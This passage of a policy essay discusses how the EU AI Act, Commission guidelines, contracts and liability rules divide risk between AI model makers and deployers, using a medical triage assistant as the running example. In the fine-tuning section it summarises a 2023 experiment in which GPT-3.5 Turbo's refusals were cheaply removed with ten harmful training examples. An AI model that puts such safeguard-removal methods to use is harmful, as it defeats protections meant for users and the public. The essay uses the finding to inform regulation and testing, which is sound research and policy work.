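The high-risk rules for listed uses were originally due in August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 delayed most of them. *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (Mondaq, 2026) gives the date for regulated products, which might apply to the triage assistant if it counts as a medical device. Until one of these dates arrives, the maker owes the firm information, but the AI Act doesn't require the firm to judge the residual risk acceptable, though medical-device law may already do so.

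### Models that customers have modified

Many firms train a model further on their own data, which is called *fine-tuning*. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), such a firm takes on a model maker's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, the limit is 10²⁵, far more than a small firm could afford. Even above the limit, the firm has to document only its own changes.

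The guidelines aren't legally binding, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) treats the one-third test as an indication, so a smaller change could still count.

The computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification changes the risk. In a 2023 experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with many requests it would previously have refused. They also found that harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but a similar change to a newer model would still use far less computing power than the limit.

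The triage firm might fine-tune its model on 5,000 patient records, changing how often the model omits a symptom. Under a statement of assumptions, the maker's figures would no longer be valid after any fine-tuning, and the firm would have to measure the error rate again.

### Contracts and usage policies

A usage policy can work as an assumption of use if it is specific. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 barred tailored medical advice without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". From this, the triage firm can tell that it needs a nurse or doctor in the process, but not whether a nurse glancing at the rating for five seconds counts as appropriate involvement.

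A blanket ban on medical use is less useful to the firm and may conflict with how the maker sells the model. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to Mondaq, providers should describe a system's intended uses consistently in instructions, contracts and marketing. A maker whose sales staff show hospitals how to use the model for triage would therefore have difficulty relying on a ban in its terms.

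Contracts also decide who pays for harm, and software suppliers commonly cap their liability at a year's fees. If the firm pays the maker €30,000 a year and a court orders the firm to pay an injured patient €2 million, the firm might recover at most €30,000. The maker then has little financial reason to reduce omissions, although only it can retrain the model. Ziosi and colleagues exclude risk transfer from their account of mitigation because it doesn't itself reduce harm.

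Companies can't use these contracts to take away the patient's own claim. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, manufacturers can't exclude their liability to an injured person by contract.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

Some makers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so that anybody can download and run it. This helps the triage firm, which can keep the same version for years. Its test results stay valid because the maker can't change the firm's copy.

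After an open release, the maker can't withdraw copies of the model or see what people do with them. It therefore accepts the risk permanently, including the risk from modified versions, and an acceptance that expires after three months would mean little. The maker should demand stronger evidence before an open release than it would for a model it runs on its own computers, and its testers should try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

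Corrections are also slow to reach users. Suppose the maker discovers that its model omits symptoms and publishes a warning. If 70% of the firms using the model see the warning and 80% of those act on it, 44% keep using the faulty version. A voluntary register of users would help the maker warn more firms.

The AI Act exempts free, open-source models from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. It still requires a written agreement when such a model forms part of a high-risk system, but the maker can hardly negotiate with thousands of users it doesn't know. A standard statement attached to the licence might be the closest practical equivalent. A firm that chooses a model without such a statement has to do the missing tests itself.

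### Who can gather the evidence

Makers argue that they can't foresee every use of their models. Van Lier and colleagues make a similar point about general-purpose robots, whose effects depend on tasks and settings far beyond those the designers anticipated. Makers can also argue that detailed lists of failures would help attackers and competitors. If makers had to accept every risk their customers create, they might refuse to supply hospitals.

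Deployers can reply that they have no way to fix a model, little power to negotiate the contract, and often too few cases to test the product. To show that the assistant under-rates fewer than one urgent patient in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 urgent patients without an error, by the rule for clean tests. If it sees ten a week, that would take nearly six years. The firm could collect that many in six weeks by combining results from 50 similar hospitals.

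The firm should therefore run the large test, while the hospital checks about 300 of its own urgent patients. Finding no errors would support an error rate below 1%, which isn't enough to confirm the firm's figure, but the check could reveal that the assistant works badly for local patients. Staff would have to rate these patients independently during the check, so that nobody waits longer because of a wrong suggestion.

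Makers can't foresee every use of their models, which is a good reason not to make them accept every downstream risk. But they should still state what they tested and assumed, as the developer of a brake sensor does without knowing which car it will go in. They have a stronger case for keeping instructions for attacking a model secret than for keeping secret how often it omits a symptom. If the firm can't get that omission rate from the maker or measure it itself, it has no basis for accepting the risk, and the hospital shouldn't use the assistant for triage.
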